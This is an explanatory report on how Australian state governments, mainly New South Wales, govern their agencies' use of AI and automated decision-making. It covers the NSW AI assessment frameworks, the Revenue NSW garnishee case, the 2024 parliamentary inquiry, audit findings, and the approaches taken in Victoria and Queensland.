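# How Australian state governments govern their own use of AI

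## What must a New South Wales agency do before it uses AI?

Australia's six states run the public hospitals, government schools, police forces and most public transport. The national government, called the Commonwealth, makes most of the law that binds companies, including corporations law, consumer law and the main privacy law for business. A firm that sells an AI product in Australia must therefore mainly follow Commonwealth law, but a public hospital in Sydney that uses the product answers mainly to the government of New South Wales (NSW), the most populous state, and to the state's privacy statutes.

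A government can instruct its own agencies through a policy, which officials can rewrite in months, whereas a law for companies has to pass through a parliament. NSW has added to or rewritten its AI rules four times since 2020. Courts enforce laws for companies, but the people who check agencies' compliance with a policy are usually other public servants, so enforcement is weaker. Agencies also have powers that no company has, such as taking an unpaid fine from someone's bank account, and they may use these powers only as an Act of Parliament allows.

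As of December 2026, an NSW agency that wants to use AI must register the use and, if the registration process requires it, assess the risk with a standard tool. It must then carry out the checks required for that risk rating, and send high-risk and critical-risk uses to an expert committee. The committee advises the agency, which makes the decision.

In these rules, AI assurance means checking, with recorded evidence, that an AI system meets set standards before and during its use. Automated decision-making (ADM) means using a fully or partly automated system, with or without AI, in government decisions that affect people. The best-known NSW failure mostly involved ADM without AI.

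### Revenue NSW and the garnishee orders

Revenue NSW collects the state's taxes and unpaid fines. When somebody ignores several notices about a fine, the agency can, without warning, issue a garnishee order, which makes a bank hand over money from the debtor's account. The NSW Ombudsman's *Annexure A* (2021), a case study by the independent officer who investigates complaints about state agencies, explains how Revenue NSW automated the process. One system stored debtors' records, and a second, a business rule engine, applied pre-programmed rules to select debtors for action. Each night a file covering thousands of them went to the major banks. Revenue NSW issued 6,905 orders in the 2010-11 financial year and over 1.6 million eight years later.

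Complaints rose too. Some people, including some living on welfare payments, found nothing left in their accounts. Revenue NSW responded in August 2016 by setting a minimum balance that an order could not touch, and in September 2018 by adding AI, a machine learning model meant to identify vulnerable people and spare them.

Neither change dealt with the legal problem. Under the state's Fines Act, an authorised person may make an order only if "satisfied" that the law permits enforcement, and that person has some discretion over which action to take. The senior barrister whom the NSW Ombudsman consulted concluded that the process was unlawful from early 2016 to March 2019 because no authorised person had reasoned about the orders. In March 2019 Revenue NSW began having a staff member approve orders in bulk when a set of traffic-light indicators showed green. The barrister doubted that this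 was enough, because approving a batch because of a green light may involve no real judgement either. Revenue NSW had not followed the Ombudsman's earlier suggestion to get expert legal advice.

According to the International Ombudsman Institute's *Ombudsman tables report "Revenue NSW"*, a later investigation found that the agency's conduct was contrary to law until March 2019 and "wrong" until March 2022. The NSW Government announced that Revenue NSW had promised to carry out all of the recommendations. The traffic lights are relevant here because NSW has relied heavily on human review as a safeguard.

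### The 2020 strategy and ethics policy

The NSW Government (2020) published its AI Strategy in November 2020, a year before the Ombudsman's report. In it, the government presented Revenue NSW's vulnerability model as a success, crediting it with over 97% accuracy and with steering about 15,000 people away from bank garnishee orders in a year. The government also promised that AI would not make unilateral decisions affecting citizens or their human rights, and that people affected by an AI-informed decision would have access to a quick review. A new AI Review Committee would look at project plans.

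The NSW AI Ethics Policy was the binding part, with five mandatory principles. The NSW Ombudsman's *Use of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) reproduces them in full. The Ombudsman's office chose to adopt them, since it is an independent statutory office and does not have to follow government policy.

The first principle, community benefit, required a project team to show that the project had a clear benefit, that the team had considered other solutions and ruled them out, and that the project fitted the priorities of the government or the agency. The fairness principle was largely about data. Teams needed a dataset representative of the problem and a data model designed with diversity and inclusion in mind, and they had to monitor models and outputs regularly. Under privacy and security, they had to build in privacy from the start, deal with cyber security risks, address the chance that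 someone could re-identify people in the data, and obtain informed consent for the data's use. They also had to complete an assurance process against all five principles.

To meet the transparency requirements, the agency had to publish the project's objective and planned outcomes, explain how people could question an AI-based decision and have it reviewed, give some insight into the data and method, and tell the community when it changed the system or used it for another purpose. Under the accountability requirements, the agency remained responsible for every AI-informed decision. People with relevant expertise had to oversee each project, the agency had to review the system's development and outcomes, and AI-based decisions always had to remain open to human review and intervention.

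The Commonwealth had published its own list in 2019, the eight voluntary principles known as Australia's AI Ethics Principles. Matched by content, the two lists line up roughly like this:

| NSW AI Ethics Policy (2020) | Closest national principles (2019) |
|---|---|
| Community benefit | Human, societal and environmental wellbeing |
| Fairness | Fairness; human-centred values (in part) |
| Privacy and security | Privacy protection and security |
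| Transparency | Transparency and explainability; contestability |
| Accountability | Accountability |
| No direct counterpart | Reliability and safety |

NSW had no separate principle that a system should work reliably, only duties to monitor it. The national list, in turn, has nothing as direct as NSW's requirement that a team first rule out solutions without AI.

### The 2022 AI Assurance Framework

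Principles alone gave project teams no procedure. The AI Assurance Framework, in force from March 2022, supplied one.

A team first worked out whether the framework applied. It covered all AI projects of NSW departments and agencies but exempted ready-made products. The law firm Gilbert + Tobin read the exemption as covering widely available commercial applications that the agency did not customise. iTnews' *NSW gov AI projects to face new risk regime* describes a broader exemption, for applications that were either widely available commercially or not customised. On both readings, an agency could adopt an unmodified commercial product without an assessment. That probably looked harmless in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT came out.

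If the framework applied, the agency appointed four Responsible Officers, one each for the use of the system's insights or decisions, the project's outcomes, technical performance, and data governance. They had to answer questions arranged under the five ethics principles at every stage from inception to handover, and periodically once the system was running.

The team used its answers to work out its own risk rating. The 2022 test used residual risk, which is the risk that remains after safeguards, rather than intrinsic risk, which is the risk before any safeguards. If the residual risk was mid-range or higher, the agency had to submit its assessment to an outside review body. Otherwise, the project could go ahead on the team's own assessment.

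iTnews reported that a project also had to go to the outside review body, whatever its rating, if it cost more than $5 million or drew on the state's $2.1 billion Digital Restart Fund. Agencies did not have to follow the body's recommendations, but they were supposed to record their reasons for rejecting any.

The weak point was the risk rating, because the people who wanted to build a system judged how well their own safeguards worked, and that judgement determined whether anyone outside reviewed the system. The cost triggers partly made up for this, because a budget is harder to understate than a risk. But cost is a poor guide to harm, since a cheap system can affect many people.

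The review body was in practice the committee promised in 2020. According to the *Strategy Overview* by Digital NSW, the part of the Department of Customer Service that runs the state's digital policy, it first met in April 2021 as the AI Advisory Committee and helped to write the framework. Brookes reported in *NSW govt to refresh AI framework* that the committee passed a dozen assessments in its first year of screening, and that every one needed changes first. One was for a facial matching project to speed up working-with-children checks. A dozen is not many for a whole state government, but the fact that all twelve needed changes suggests that the committee was finding things the self-assessments had missed, at least among the large or risky projects that reached it.

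### The 2024 revision

In mid-2024 the government renamed the instrument the AI Assessment Framework (AIAF) and built it into the Digital Assurance Framework, which NSW has used to oversee its technology projects since 2017. The Agency for Clinical Innovation's *National and state requirements* shows that all agencies that used AI had to comply, including the public hospital system.

The NSW Government's *The NSW AI Assessment Framework* (2024) requires teams to start with a set of screening questions. Teams check whether the system produces or directly influences an administrative decision, sets off real-world actions, operates without a human starting it, or automates a critical step in a decision. They also check whether it involves sensitive data, could cause harm if it fails or is misused, or produces outputs that nobody can explain. If any answer is yes, or the team is in doubt, it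 must treat the system as having potentially elevated risk. One of the framework's examples, automating a decision tree for fines administration, closely resembles the Revenue NSW case.

The sources disagree about the criteria for referring a project to the AI Review Committee. The NSW Government's announcement, *New AI Framework upholds safe use of transformative technology*, said the committee would consider projects that both cost more than $5 million and were higher risk. The Australian Government Architecture, a federal catalogue of digital policies, gives a test based only on risk, under which a project is escalated if its risk stays high or greater after all controls. The NSW Ombudsman's own policy states the same test. Agencies probably applied the risk test, since the Ombudsman's office wrote it into a working procedure.

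On either account, the 2024 version narrowed outside review. The threshold rose from mid-range to high, so a project with mid-range residual risk no longer had to go to the committee. A large budget alone did not send a project there either. Large projects still received central oversight under the Digital Assurance Framework, but from officials rather than the committee. One change favoured more review. Digital NSW explained at the time that solutions using generative AI, which produces text or images, now counted as higher risk.

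Reporting duties also grew under Digital NSW's *AI Assessment Framework Guidance* (2024). Departments prepare compliance plans that track their progress with the framework, and agencies publish regular transparency reports on high-risk or customer-facing systems, including any incidents.

### The January 2026 redesign

An official interviewed by Digital NSW said the old AI Assessment Framework (AIAF) could take more than 40 hours and a lot of expert time to complete, even for a trivial use of AI. The Office for AI, a unit within Digital NSW announced in September 2025, released a redesigned AIAF in January 2026. The office worked on the scoring with Data61, the data science arm of Australia's national science agency, CSIRO.

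An agency now answers 16 questions in a spreadsheet, including how autonomously the system works, what data it uses and what decisions it influences. This takes 15 to 30 minutes. The spreadsheet then calculates the rating, which the team used to choose itself.

CSIRO's *Building trust in government AI* describes how the tool calculates risk. Three dimensions make up what CSIRO calls intrinsic risk, which would exist even if a human did the task: the task's purpose and domain, whether harm would be irreversible, and who would suffer it. Seven more dimensions make up design risk, including autonomy, data sensitivity, security, and whether people can get a wrong result corrected. The tool passes the answers through four layers of logic. The first checks for intrinsically risky uses, and the second for dangerous combinations, such as sensitive data with no means of redress. The third checks for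 high risks that the first two missed. The fourth adds up a score and compares it with the earlier results to find odd cases. The tool also uses a list of 32 predefined critical uses, including health diagnosis.

Digital NSW uses "intrinsic risk" more loosely than CSIRO does, to mean the whole rating before mitigations. An agency can lower its rating by changing the system's design, for instance by giving it less autonomy, but not by listing safeguards, because the assessment's designers deliberately left out questions about which safeguards a team has in place.

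The sources also differ on the number of risk levels, of which there are four: low, medium, high and critical. Digital NSW's *NSW Artificial Intelligence Assessment Framework* (2024), a web page since updated for the redesign, and the committee's own page both refer to high and critical as separate ratings. In the interview the official named only low, medium and high, perhaps because high and critical ratings both lead to the committee.

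This mostly widened outside review. Under the 2022 and 2024 versions, a team could avoid the committee by concluding that its safeguards had reduced the risk. Now an inherently risky system goes to the committee however good its safeguards are. The framework also extended to all government use of AI, whether or not it was part of a project, which ended the old exemption for ready-made products.

The agency still supplies the 16 answers, and a careless or hopeful answer will consistently produce a wrong rating. CSIRO tested the logic on more than 2,400 use cases, but only 20 of these had a known correct rating, and it published no error rate. iTnews' *NSW gov to make AI risk assessments less "subjective"* reported that agencies would not have to reassess systems already in use unless their scope, risk or features had changed greatly.

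### A public chatbot, step by step

The example of a high-risk use in the NSW Government's *NSW strengthens AI oversight with modernised framework* is a chatbot that helps people apply for government services. Under the January 2026 version of the framework, the agency would have handled it as follows.

1. The team records what the chatbot is for, who the responsible officer is and the date, and confirms that it has the right expertise to hand.
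2. It answers the 16 questions. The chatbot could collect sensitive personal information and could influence the advice people receive, so the tool rates it high.
3. The rating triggers mandatory safeguards: a privacy impact assessment, cyber security and legal reviews, and accessibility requirements.
4. The team can work through a further bank of questions to find more specific risks and matching controls. Digital NSW recommends this step without requiring it.
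5. The agency records the sign-off, files the workbook, enters the chatbot in its AI register and refers it to the AI Review Committee.
6. The committee advises, and the agency decides whether to launch.

If the agency later connected the chatbot to a new dataset, or let it do something new, it would have to run the assessment again.

In 2022, the agency would not have had to show the same chatbot to anyone outside if it cost under $5 million, received no money from the Digital Restart Fund and had low residual risk in the team's own opinion. The older process worked when a team was frank about the risks. Digital NSW cites EduChat, a chatbot for schools, whose developers used the 2022 framework to identify high risks and took particular care over sensitive topics such as mental health.

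### The July 2026 Operational Policy

The NSW AI Operational Policy replaced the NSW AI Ethics Policy in July 2026, and a government circular, DCS-2026-02, makes the new policy mandatory. *NSW govt issues AI Operational Policy* (Gliddon, 2026) lists what agencies must do. Each agency must appoint an accountable official to oversee the policy and deal with the Office for AI. It must also set up governance and assurance of its AI use, through existing functions where possible. It must register every AI use case on the AIAF's online platform, apply the AIAF where registration shows that a use needs assessment, and refer high-risk and critical-risk uses to the committee.

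Agencies must now register more uses of AI than they must assess. In January they had to assess every use but register only high and critical ones. Since July they have had to register every use on the platform, and some need no assessment after that. This should give the Office for AI a far better view of what agencies are doing. It also makes the registration step very important, because a use filtered out there never gets a rating.

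Agencies must now follow Australia's AI Ethics Principles instead of the five NSW ones. These principles are voluntary nationally but compulsory for NSW agencies, and they add a separate principle for reliability and safety. They call for human oversight and for a way to contest outcomes when a system significantly affects someone. The old NSW wording was stricter because it made every AI-based decision open to human review and required every team to rule out alternatives to AI.

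The policy is not mandatory for local councils, universities or outside suppliers. It also excludes ordinary automation and analytics that run on fixed logic, as long as they produce no predictions or recommendations that feed into decisions. Gliddon lists deterministic rules-based processes among the examples. Revenue NSW's original system was a business rule engine, so on a natural reading the policy today would not cover the part that emptied people's accounts, although one could argue that the system's selection of debtors amounted to a recommendation. The policy would cover the machine learning model that was supposed to protect those people. The Fines Act and the general law on government decisions would still apply to both the rule engine and the model.

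The AI Review Committee has the same power over the uses that do reach it as it had in 2022. It cannot stop a project, and agencies keep full authority to switch a system on after hearing the committee's objections. Digital NSW's *AI Review Committee* lists twelve members, with Edward Santow, a former national Human Rights Commissioner, as chair. Most come from universities, business and non-profit bodies. Two are serving officials: the head of Digital NSW and an assistant police commissioner.

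## What did the 2024 New South Wales inquiry recommend, and what has changed since?

In June 2023 a committee of the Legislative Council, the upper house of the NSW Parliament, decided on its own initiative to hold an inquiry into AI in the state. It received 50 submissions and held two hearings in March 2024. The committee reported on 25 July 2024 and made 12 recommendations, ranging from community education to consistent governance of AI (NSW Parliament, *Inquiry into Artificial Intelligence in New South Wales*, 2024).

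The government replied to the inquiry in October 2024. It has since set up a central AI office and told agencies to register their uses of AI, but it resisted a full register of automated decision-making systems and a chief AI officer for the state. Several other recommendations have had no visible result.

### The evidence on automated decisions

The committee had a rough picture of the automated decision-making (ADM) systems agencies were using, which the people who wrote the 2020 and 2022 rules had lacked. On 8 March 2024, the day of the first hearing, the NSW Ombudsman reported to Parliament on ADM across state agencies and local councils. According to the University of Sydney's *Ground-breaking research informs NSW AI inquiry* (2024), this was the first systematic attempt to map ADM in any Australian jurisdiction, and the researchers presented their findings at that hearing.

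The Ombudsman paid for *Automated Decision-Making in NSW* (Weatherall, Henman and colleagues, 2024), and a team from the ADM+S Centre, which several universities share, carried out the research independently. The team defined automated decision-making broadly, including systems that only recommend a decision or collect facts for one, whether or not they use AI. They left out purely internal processes and clinical decisions in hospitals. They surveyed public servants, searched websites, annual reports and procurement data for signs of automation, and interviewed officials for five case studies.

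The survey covered 206 state departments and agencies, of which 77 replied. Of those, 46 used automated decision-making (ADM) or planned to. They listed 136 systems, about a third of which were still planned, in development or on trial. Of the 128 local councils, 35 replied, and 14 of those listed another 77 systems. Councils' own publications pointed to 150 possible systems at 67 councils, so the survey probably missed much of their use of ADM.

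Most of these systems used relatively simple technology. The most common type at state level was structured decision-making, such as a decision tree that guides an official, which appeared in 45 of the 99 systems the team could classify by technology. The stakes varied widely. Residents of one regional council could use an online tool to check whether they needed a permit to prune a tree. Corrective Services, which runs the state's prisons, used a partly automated decision tree to classify inmates and planned to add predictive analytics.

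Simple automation could still go wrong. NSW had automated birth registration by matching hospital records against what parents entered. State law prohibits obscene or offensive names, but the designers had not planned for anyone submitting one, and a journalist registered a child as "Methamphetamine Rules". Legal advice might have caught this oversight, but in the researchers' more detailed follow-up survey, which received 26 responses, fewer than half of the systems had any legal input at the design stage. Only four had gone through the AI Assurance Framework, which was then fairly new.

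The counts are incomplete and depend on how officials defined a system. Replies were voluntary, and the Department of Customer Service, which houses Digital NSW, sent no consolidated reply, although some of its units answered. Many public servants objected to the label "ADM", preferring terms such as "workflow system", and some thought it applied only to systems that replaced a human decision-maker. The team also let officials decide where one system ended and the next began. Weatherall and colleagues therefore called the result a mapping, not a count, and the figure of 136 is not a sound basis for estimating a total for the state.

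Agencies kept reporting systems to the NSW Ombudsman after the survey closed in October 2023. The Ombudsman's *Compendium of ADM systems* (2024) combines the academics' data with later information from agencies. It lists 275 systems in use or planned, according to the International Ombudsman Institute's *A map of automated decision-making in the NSW public sector*.

### New law or existing law

Chapter 4 of the committee's report deals with a disagreement over whether AI needs new legislation or whether existing law is enough.

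There is a decent case for relying on existing law to govern government decisions. Officials must have legal authority to make a decision, follow fair procedures and exercise any discretion Parliament has given them, whatever software they use. The Ombudsman applied existing law, without an AI statute, to find that Revenue NSW had acted contrary to law when it automated its garnishee orders.

People can only challenge a system if they know about it. Weatherall and colleagues pointed out that no state agency or council was specifically required to report its use of automated decision-making, and that people affected by a decision might never learn that it had been used. The garnishee process ran unlawfully for about three years. Councils were also using cameras and image analysis, sometimes in ways that raised privacy questions. No specific legislation covered this use, and councils did not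 have to apply the state's AI framework.

This evidence supports a fairly narrow new disclosure law better than it supports a general AI Act. The Ombudsman, Paul Miller, argued that people are entitled to know what role automated decision-making (ADM) played in any decision that materially affects their rights or interests. According to FST Media, he also agreed with the researchers that voluntary reporting would not be enough to keep ADM visible. The committee recommended a legal gap analysis, a review of where existing law fails to deal with AI.

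### The government's response

In October 2024 the government supported four of the recommendations, supported another four in principle, noted two for further consideration and did not support one. The remaining recommendation was addressed to the Legislative Council rather than the government.

The government supported the inquiry's recommendation for an AI office in principle but, according to InnovationAus' *NSW government sets up centralised AI office*, agreed only to investigate having one. The recommendation did eventually lead to an office. The government was more reluctant about a full register of automated decision-making (ADM) and a chief AI officer.

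Weatherall and colleagues saw clear benefits in a public register but also set out most of the arguments against one. Agencies are short of staff, and any new reporting duty takes staff time. If the definition is too wide, important entries such as the inmate classification system will be hard to find among tree-pruning tools and parking permits. A register can also give false comfort, since listing a biased system does not make it less biased. Nor is it a good way to notify people that a machine helped decide their case, because hardly anybody will check a government register.

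The objection about cost is weaker now because agencies have had to register every use of AI with the government since July 2026. Publishing a short description of the important uses would add little work, although some suppliers would object that the information is commercially confidential. Clutter could be avoided fairly simply, using an idea Weatherall and colleagues borrowed from the state's freedom of information law. That law sorts government contracts into three classes with different levels of disclosure. An ADM register could likewise require more detail about a system that makes or enforces decisions than about one that only captures data.

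The remaining objection is the burden of registering automation that doesn't use AI, which the July 2026 policy mostly leaves out. That burden is real, but the argument for a register is strongest here, because the rule engine that selected people for garnishee orders used no AI, and many of the decision trees in the mapping study probably didn't either. Weatherall and colleagues argued that the scope of disclosure should depend on what a system does to people, not on the kind of technology it uses. None of the objections gives a good reason for limiting the register to AI.

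The argument for a chief AI officer is that the researchers could not easily find a person or team in any agency who knew about all of its automated decision-making. They also noted that the United States government had proposed a Chief AI Officer for each federal agency. But NSW already has officials in charge of digital technology, and AI now comes built into ordinary office software, so a separate AI chief might duplicate their work or blur who is responsible for what.

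Later evidence partly supports the objection. The Audit Office of NSW, the state's public auditor, examined ten agencies in 2026 and found that all of them had considered who was accountable for AI, without needing to give anyone the title. The same agencies were much weaker on the details of managing risk and buying AI, as described below. A statewide chief might have helped with that, or might only have produced more guidance.

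### Where the recommendations stand

| Recommendation | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| An AI office for NSW | Announced in September 2025, with an initial two-year term |
| A chief AI officer for the state | No known appointment |
| AI officers in agencies | Since July 2026 each agency must appoint an accountable official for AI |
| A public register | Agencies register AI uses with the government; no known statewide public register |
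| A legal gap analysis | No known published result |
| A joint standing committee of Parliament on AI | No known committee |
| Better procurement of AI | No clear statewide result; auditors found little change in agencies |

The AI office is the clearest result. iTnews' *NSW government unveils new Office for AI* reported that Laura Christie, the chief information and digital officer of the Department of Customer Service, oversees it. The leadership role therefore went to an existing digital executive, which would largely suit an opponent of a separate chief AI officer. The office writes the operational policy, puts the AIAF into practice across government and helps agencies adopt AI. It therefore both promotes AI and sets the rules for it, and these roles may sometimes conflict.

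On the day it announced the office, the government also gave the AI Review Committee its first independent chair, according to InnovationAus.

The office's two-year term is awkward because, counted from the announcement, it ends in about September 2027, little more than a year after the office's main policy took effect. If the government does not renew the office, someone will still have to run the registration platform and read what agencies enter. Digital NSW could presumably take this work back, but it would need the staff.

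The accountable officials required since July 2026 are similar to the agency AI officers that the committee wanted. They also address the researchers' complaint about not knowing whom to ask, at least for AI.

### What the auditors found

The Auditor-General, who heads the Audit Office, reports to Parliament and is not part of the department that writes the AI rules. The Audit Office looked at AI in the largest state agencies in 2025 and 2026.

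iTnews' *NSW auditor* reports that in their 2025 review, the state's auditors counted 357 AI tools at 21 of the 26 largest agencies, some of them still on trial. Fifteen of the 21 kept a central inventory, and fewer than half had their own AI policy or had worked AI into existing frameworks. Some said they relied on the statewide ethics policy. The auditors thought this was not enough, because a list of principles does not set out who approves a new use at a particular agency or where its staff can report misuse. IDM's *IT Governance Lacking in NSW Public Sector* adds that only a quarter of agencies had a strategy for getting the most out of AI, and that the Auditor-General wanted better governance in place by June 2026.

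The Audit Office of NSW's *Internal controls and governance 2026* (2026) examines fewer agencies in more detail. The auditors chose ten that used AI most heavily or had the most to gain from it. All ten had an AI register, but four of the registers listed only the AI that had gone through the state's assessment framework. This is a serious gap, because those registers cannot be used to find systems that were never assessed.

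The auditors also examined 15 projects, five of which cost more than $5 million. Agencies had assessed 13 of them under the framework, and the other two predated it. Four of the 15 had no cyber risk assessment. Assessing 13 of 15 projects is a good result, but the auditors picked them from agencies with significant AI programs, so it is weak evidence about smaller agencies or tools that weren't treated as projects. The auditors also mainly checked whether an assessment existed, so completed assessments may still contain poor judgements.

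It is somewhat unclear whether agencies must assess AI systems they already use. iTnews reported that the January 2026 version of the framework did not require agencies to reassess systems already in use unless those systems changed greatly. The Audit Office accepts that agencies need not apply the framework retrospectively, but it reads the guidance as covering a system's whole life, which means agencies must assess existing systems as part of managing them. It recommended that agencies assess all AI that requires assessment by 30 June 2027. The auditors' reading seems safer, because otherwise an agency could run its oldest AI indefinitely without checking it against the rules.

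The auditors also checked whether each agency had adapted its ordinary procedures to AI. Eight of the ten had considered staff training, and seven reported regularly on AI to senior managers or governance bodies. Only five had considered AI in their risk management, and only four had considered it in their IT policies, including how to test a system for bias before and after launch. Half had an AI policy. Most did not centrally track their AI costs, even though suppliers increasingly charge by the amount of computing used, which makes bills hard to predict.

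Procurement was the weakest area. One agency in ten had considered what AI meant for its procurement documents and contracts. The national framework that ministers agreed in 2024 calls for care in procurement, but the Audit Office notes that this is not mandatory for NSW agencies. Contracts matter because a lot of AI now enters government when suppliers add it to software that agencies already own. Weatherall and colleagues raised this problem in their March 2024 report, asking when switching on a new AI feature should trigger a fresh assessment. An agency with a suitable contract can insist that the supplier tell it before adding AI, but otherwise it may find out from the release notes.

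The two years are hard to compare because the samples differ. The share of agencies with an inventory rose from 15 of 21 to 10 of 10, but the 2026 agencies were heavier users of AI, and heavier users are likely to be better organised. The share with an AI policy was still only half.

The 2026 audit also could not test the NSW AI Operational Policy because the old ethics policy still applied during the audit period. The Office for AI told the auditors that the new policy would improve some of the matters they had raised. This is plausible for the registers but less clear for procurement.

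Local councils are further behind. Oyetunji, in *Auditor General's message*, reported that most councils had no AI strategy or governance. Councils do not have to follow the Operational Policy, so the state's AI rules still do not cover the cameras that worried the researchers in 2024.

### The seatbelt cameras

The 2026 audit describes a case in which the safeguards seem to have worked. In July 2024 Transport for NSW, the state's transport agency, began using AI to detect drivers and passengers who were not wearing seatbelts properly. Cameras photograph passing vehicles, and a private company's system estimates whether each image shows an offence. The program is meant to reach nearly every driver in the state each year. It was among the first projects to go before the AI Review Committee.

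Transport for NSW began by defining the cameras' purpose, which was to change drivers' behaviour, because police could not check enough cars by hand to do so. The agency asked Monash University's accident research centre to model the cameras' effect, and the centre estimated that they would prevent 17 to 26 deaths and 41 to 62 serious injuries over five years. The agency also identified early that the law would have to change, and Parliament passed the amendments in 2023, before the program started.

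Most of the images never reach a human, and the system promptly deletes those that show no offence. Before trained staff see the rest, the system crops them to the relevant part and may pixelate faces. At least three people review each possible offence and can reject it, and a Revenue NSW officer makes the final decision to issue a penalty. The driver can then ask for a review or go to court.

This is much stronger human review than approving a batch of orders because a light is green, since each reviewer looks at a photo of one person and can see whether the belt is on. It also suits the task unusually well, because a photo settles most seatbelt cases, whereas nobody can tell from a glance at a screen whether a debtor is vulnerable. The Audit Office doesn't report how often reviewers reject the system's suggestions, which would be the best evidence of whether they simply agree with it. It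 does report early data suggesting that more people are wearing seatbelts properly.

### Revenue NSW, five years on

The Audit Office also audited Revenue NSW again in 2025, this time on how it treats people in financial hardship. In its 2020 strategy, the government had said that the agency's machine learning model for identifying vulnerable people was over 97% accurate. Cyber Daily, quoting the audit, reports that the model's overall accuracy was 83% in April 2025. Revenue NSW had set no accuracy target, so the auditors could not tell whether the agency considered 83% good enough.

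An overall figure also doesn't show which kinds of errors the model makes. If the model wrongly marks someone as vulnerable, the state may collect the fine later or by other means, but a vulnerable person the model misses may lose money they need for rent.

Revenue NSW had not reassessed its AI against the ethical requirements of the state's framework, and it was not obliged to. iTnews' *Revenue NSW directed to document its AI risk* reported that the agency had not revisited its risk assessments for the garnishee systems since 2023. The auditors gave it until October 2026 to have a current risk assessment for every automated and AI tool and to document the accuracy it expected of each. These requirements cover automation as well as AI, so they are broader than the Operational Policy.

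The Audit Office of NSW's *Audit Work Plan 2026–2029* (2026) schedules a performance audit of agencies' AI systems to begin in the 2026-27 financial year. The audit will examine whether selected agencies have designed and run their systems to manage risks, monitor what the systems do and achieve the intended results.

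## How do Victoria, Queensland and Western Australia control their agencies' use of AI?

Western Australia has the system most like that of NSW. Its agencies assess their own AI projects, and an expert board advises on the riskier ones. Queensland agencies must also assess the risks, but no outside body has to review their assessments. Victoria's only known statewide AI rule covers generative AI alone, and agencies there are not required to do an AI-specific risk assessment.

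### Victoria's guideline on generative AI

The Victorian Government's *The safe and responsible use of Generative AI* (2024) is an administrative guideline that binds public service bodies and public entities, along with their staff, contractors, consultants and volunteers. The head of the state's Department of Premier and Cabinet issued it in November 2024 under the Public Administration Act. An organisation can depart from the guideline, but its head must give the department written reasons.

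The guideline has six minimum safeguards. Staff should prefer agency-approved tools to public ones such as the free version of ChatGPT. They may put only public information into an unapproved tool, and only information up to the sensitivity level their agency allows into an approved one. Agencies must make staff aware of the risks and monitor their use of both kinds of tool. Staff remain responsible for the accuracy of their work, and existing laws, including those on privacy, public records and human rights, still apply.

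The closest equivalent to an AI assessment is the approval of a tool. The agency carries out privacy, cyber security and legal assessments under its ordinary IT procedures, and no one outside the agency has to review them.

Under the guideline, staff also should not use generative AI to make decisions, carry out assessments or take other administrative actions. This ban appears to be broad, though it is in the explanation of what generative AI is, not among the six safeguards. According to another passage, relying on unverified AI content to support a decision may breach the guideline, which suggests that verified content may be acceptable. In its advice to staff, the Victorian Government applies the limit to actions that may have consequences for people or organisations. In one of its examples of misuse, a procurement official uploads confidential bids to a public tool and has it rank them.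 The official could not explain the ranking to a losing bidder.

### Victoria's privacy regulator

The Office of the Victorian Information Commissioner (OVIC) regulates privacy and information security in the state's public sector. It updated its expectations for generative AI in June 2026, mainly to clarify its position on decision-making. The legal basis is the Privacy and Data Protection Act 2014, which contains ten Information Privacy Principles on how agencies collect, use, protect and share personal information.

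OVIC's *Use of publicly available Generative AI tools in the Victorian public sector* (2026) rules out entering any personal information into public tools. The company that owns the tool may keep the information indefinitely, probably outside Victoria. OVIC had already investigated a child protection worker's use of ChatGPT. OVIC expects agencies to do a security risk assessment before staff use a public tool, and to notify it if anyone enters information that isn't public. Staff should not use these tools to formulate decisions that affect people.

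An enterprise generative AI tool is one that an agency buys and runs in its own secure environment. Before buying one, an agency should assess the security risks and the effects on privacy, according to OVIC's *Use of enterprise Generative AI tools in the Victorian public sector* (2026). A single privacy assessment probably won't be enough, because different teams will use the tool for different things. OVIC also treats personal information that a tool generates as newly collected. If a manager has a tool summarise someone's CV, the agency needs a proper reason to collect that summary, even though it already holds the CV.

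OVIC is less strict about decisions here than for public tools, because it expects agencies to take care rather than abstain. But it defines decisions broadly, including earlier steps such as research or summarising evidence if they materially assist the decision-maker.

In its invented but believable example, someone sends a regulator a 20-page complaint about a government department and seeks $20,000. A complaints officer uses an AI tool to cut the complaint to two pages and sends only the summary to the department, which admits the conduct but calls it trivial and offers $1,000. The complainant later reads the summary and finds that it left out crucial allegations and played down the harm. OVIC considers this a likely breach of the principle that personal information must be accurate and complete. The AI tool made no decision, so a rule limited to automated decisions would not cover this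 case.

Victoria has no known statewide rule specifically for non-generative AI, such as models that score people for risk or match faces. The Queensland Audit Office's *Managing the ethical risks of artificial intelligence* (2025), which compares all the states and territories, lists only the generative AI guideline as Victoria's AI policy. General law still applies, including the privacy principles and the state's human rights charter, and some agencies have their own rules, such as Victoria Police's AI ethics framework. Victoria agreed to the National assurance framework in 2024 and encourages staff to use it, but in June 2026 the state was still developing its own tool for applying it.

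Neither the guideline nor OVIC's guidance requires Victorian agencies to publish a list of their AI systems. The law requires each agency to have a privacy policy, and OVIC says this policy should make clear when an AI tool handles personal information.

### Queensland's 2024 policy and the FAIRA

Queensland's AI governance policy, released in September 2024, covers all kinds of AI and binds departments and statutory bodies. Agencies must assess the risks of AI before using it and must set up governance arrangements based on ISO 38507, according to *Release of Queensland Government Artificial Intelligence Policy*, a summary by Crown Law, the government's legal office.

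ISO 38507 is an international standard on how an organisation's leaders should govern its use of AI. It does not set performance levels for particular systems. An agency has to decide who is accountable, assign oversight to a body, and manage AI risks alongside its other risks. Queensland's current policy requires agencies only to set up their arrangements "with regard to" the standard, and they can build on their existing IT or risk governance. This is looser than the Queensland Audit Office suggested when it described Queensland as the first Australian jurisdiction to make compliance compulsory.

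For the risk assessment, the state offers the Foundational AI Risk Assessment (FAIRA). A team of technical, policy and operational staff completes it, ideally over several workshops. The Queensland Government's *Foundational artificial intelligence risk assessment framework* (2024) has three parts:

- **Part A, the components analysis.** The team describes the system under nine headings, including its inputs and outputs, how people interact with it, whom it affects and who monitors it. The team must state whether the system can turn a decision into action without a person's involvement, and whether any output leaves without a human check.
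- **Part B, the values assessment.** The team takes each of Australia's AI Ethics Principles in turn and records the benefits, the risks and what could reduce those risks.
- **Part C, the controls.** The team has nothing to fill in here. This part is a menu of possible safeguards for executives, managers, and technical, policy and engagement staff, such as creating an oversight committee or trying out a limited version first.

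Unlike the NSW spreadsheet, the FAIRA produces no overall risk rating. The team records the risks it finds in the agency's ordinary risk register, and the agency decides what to do about them. A Queensland team could document a serious risk thoroughly without anyone outside the agency learning of it.

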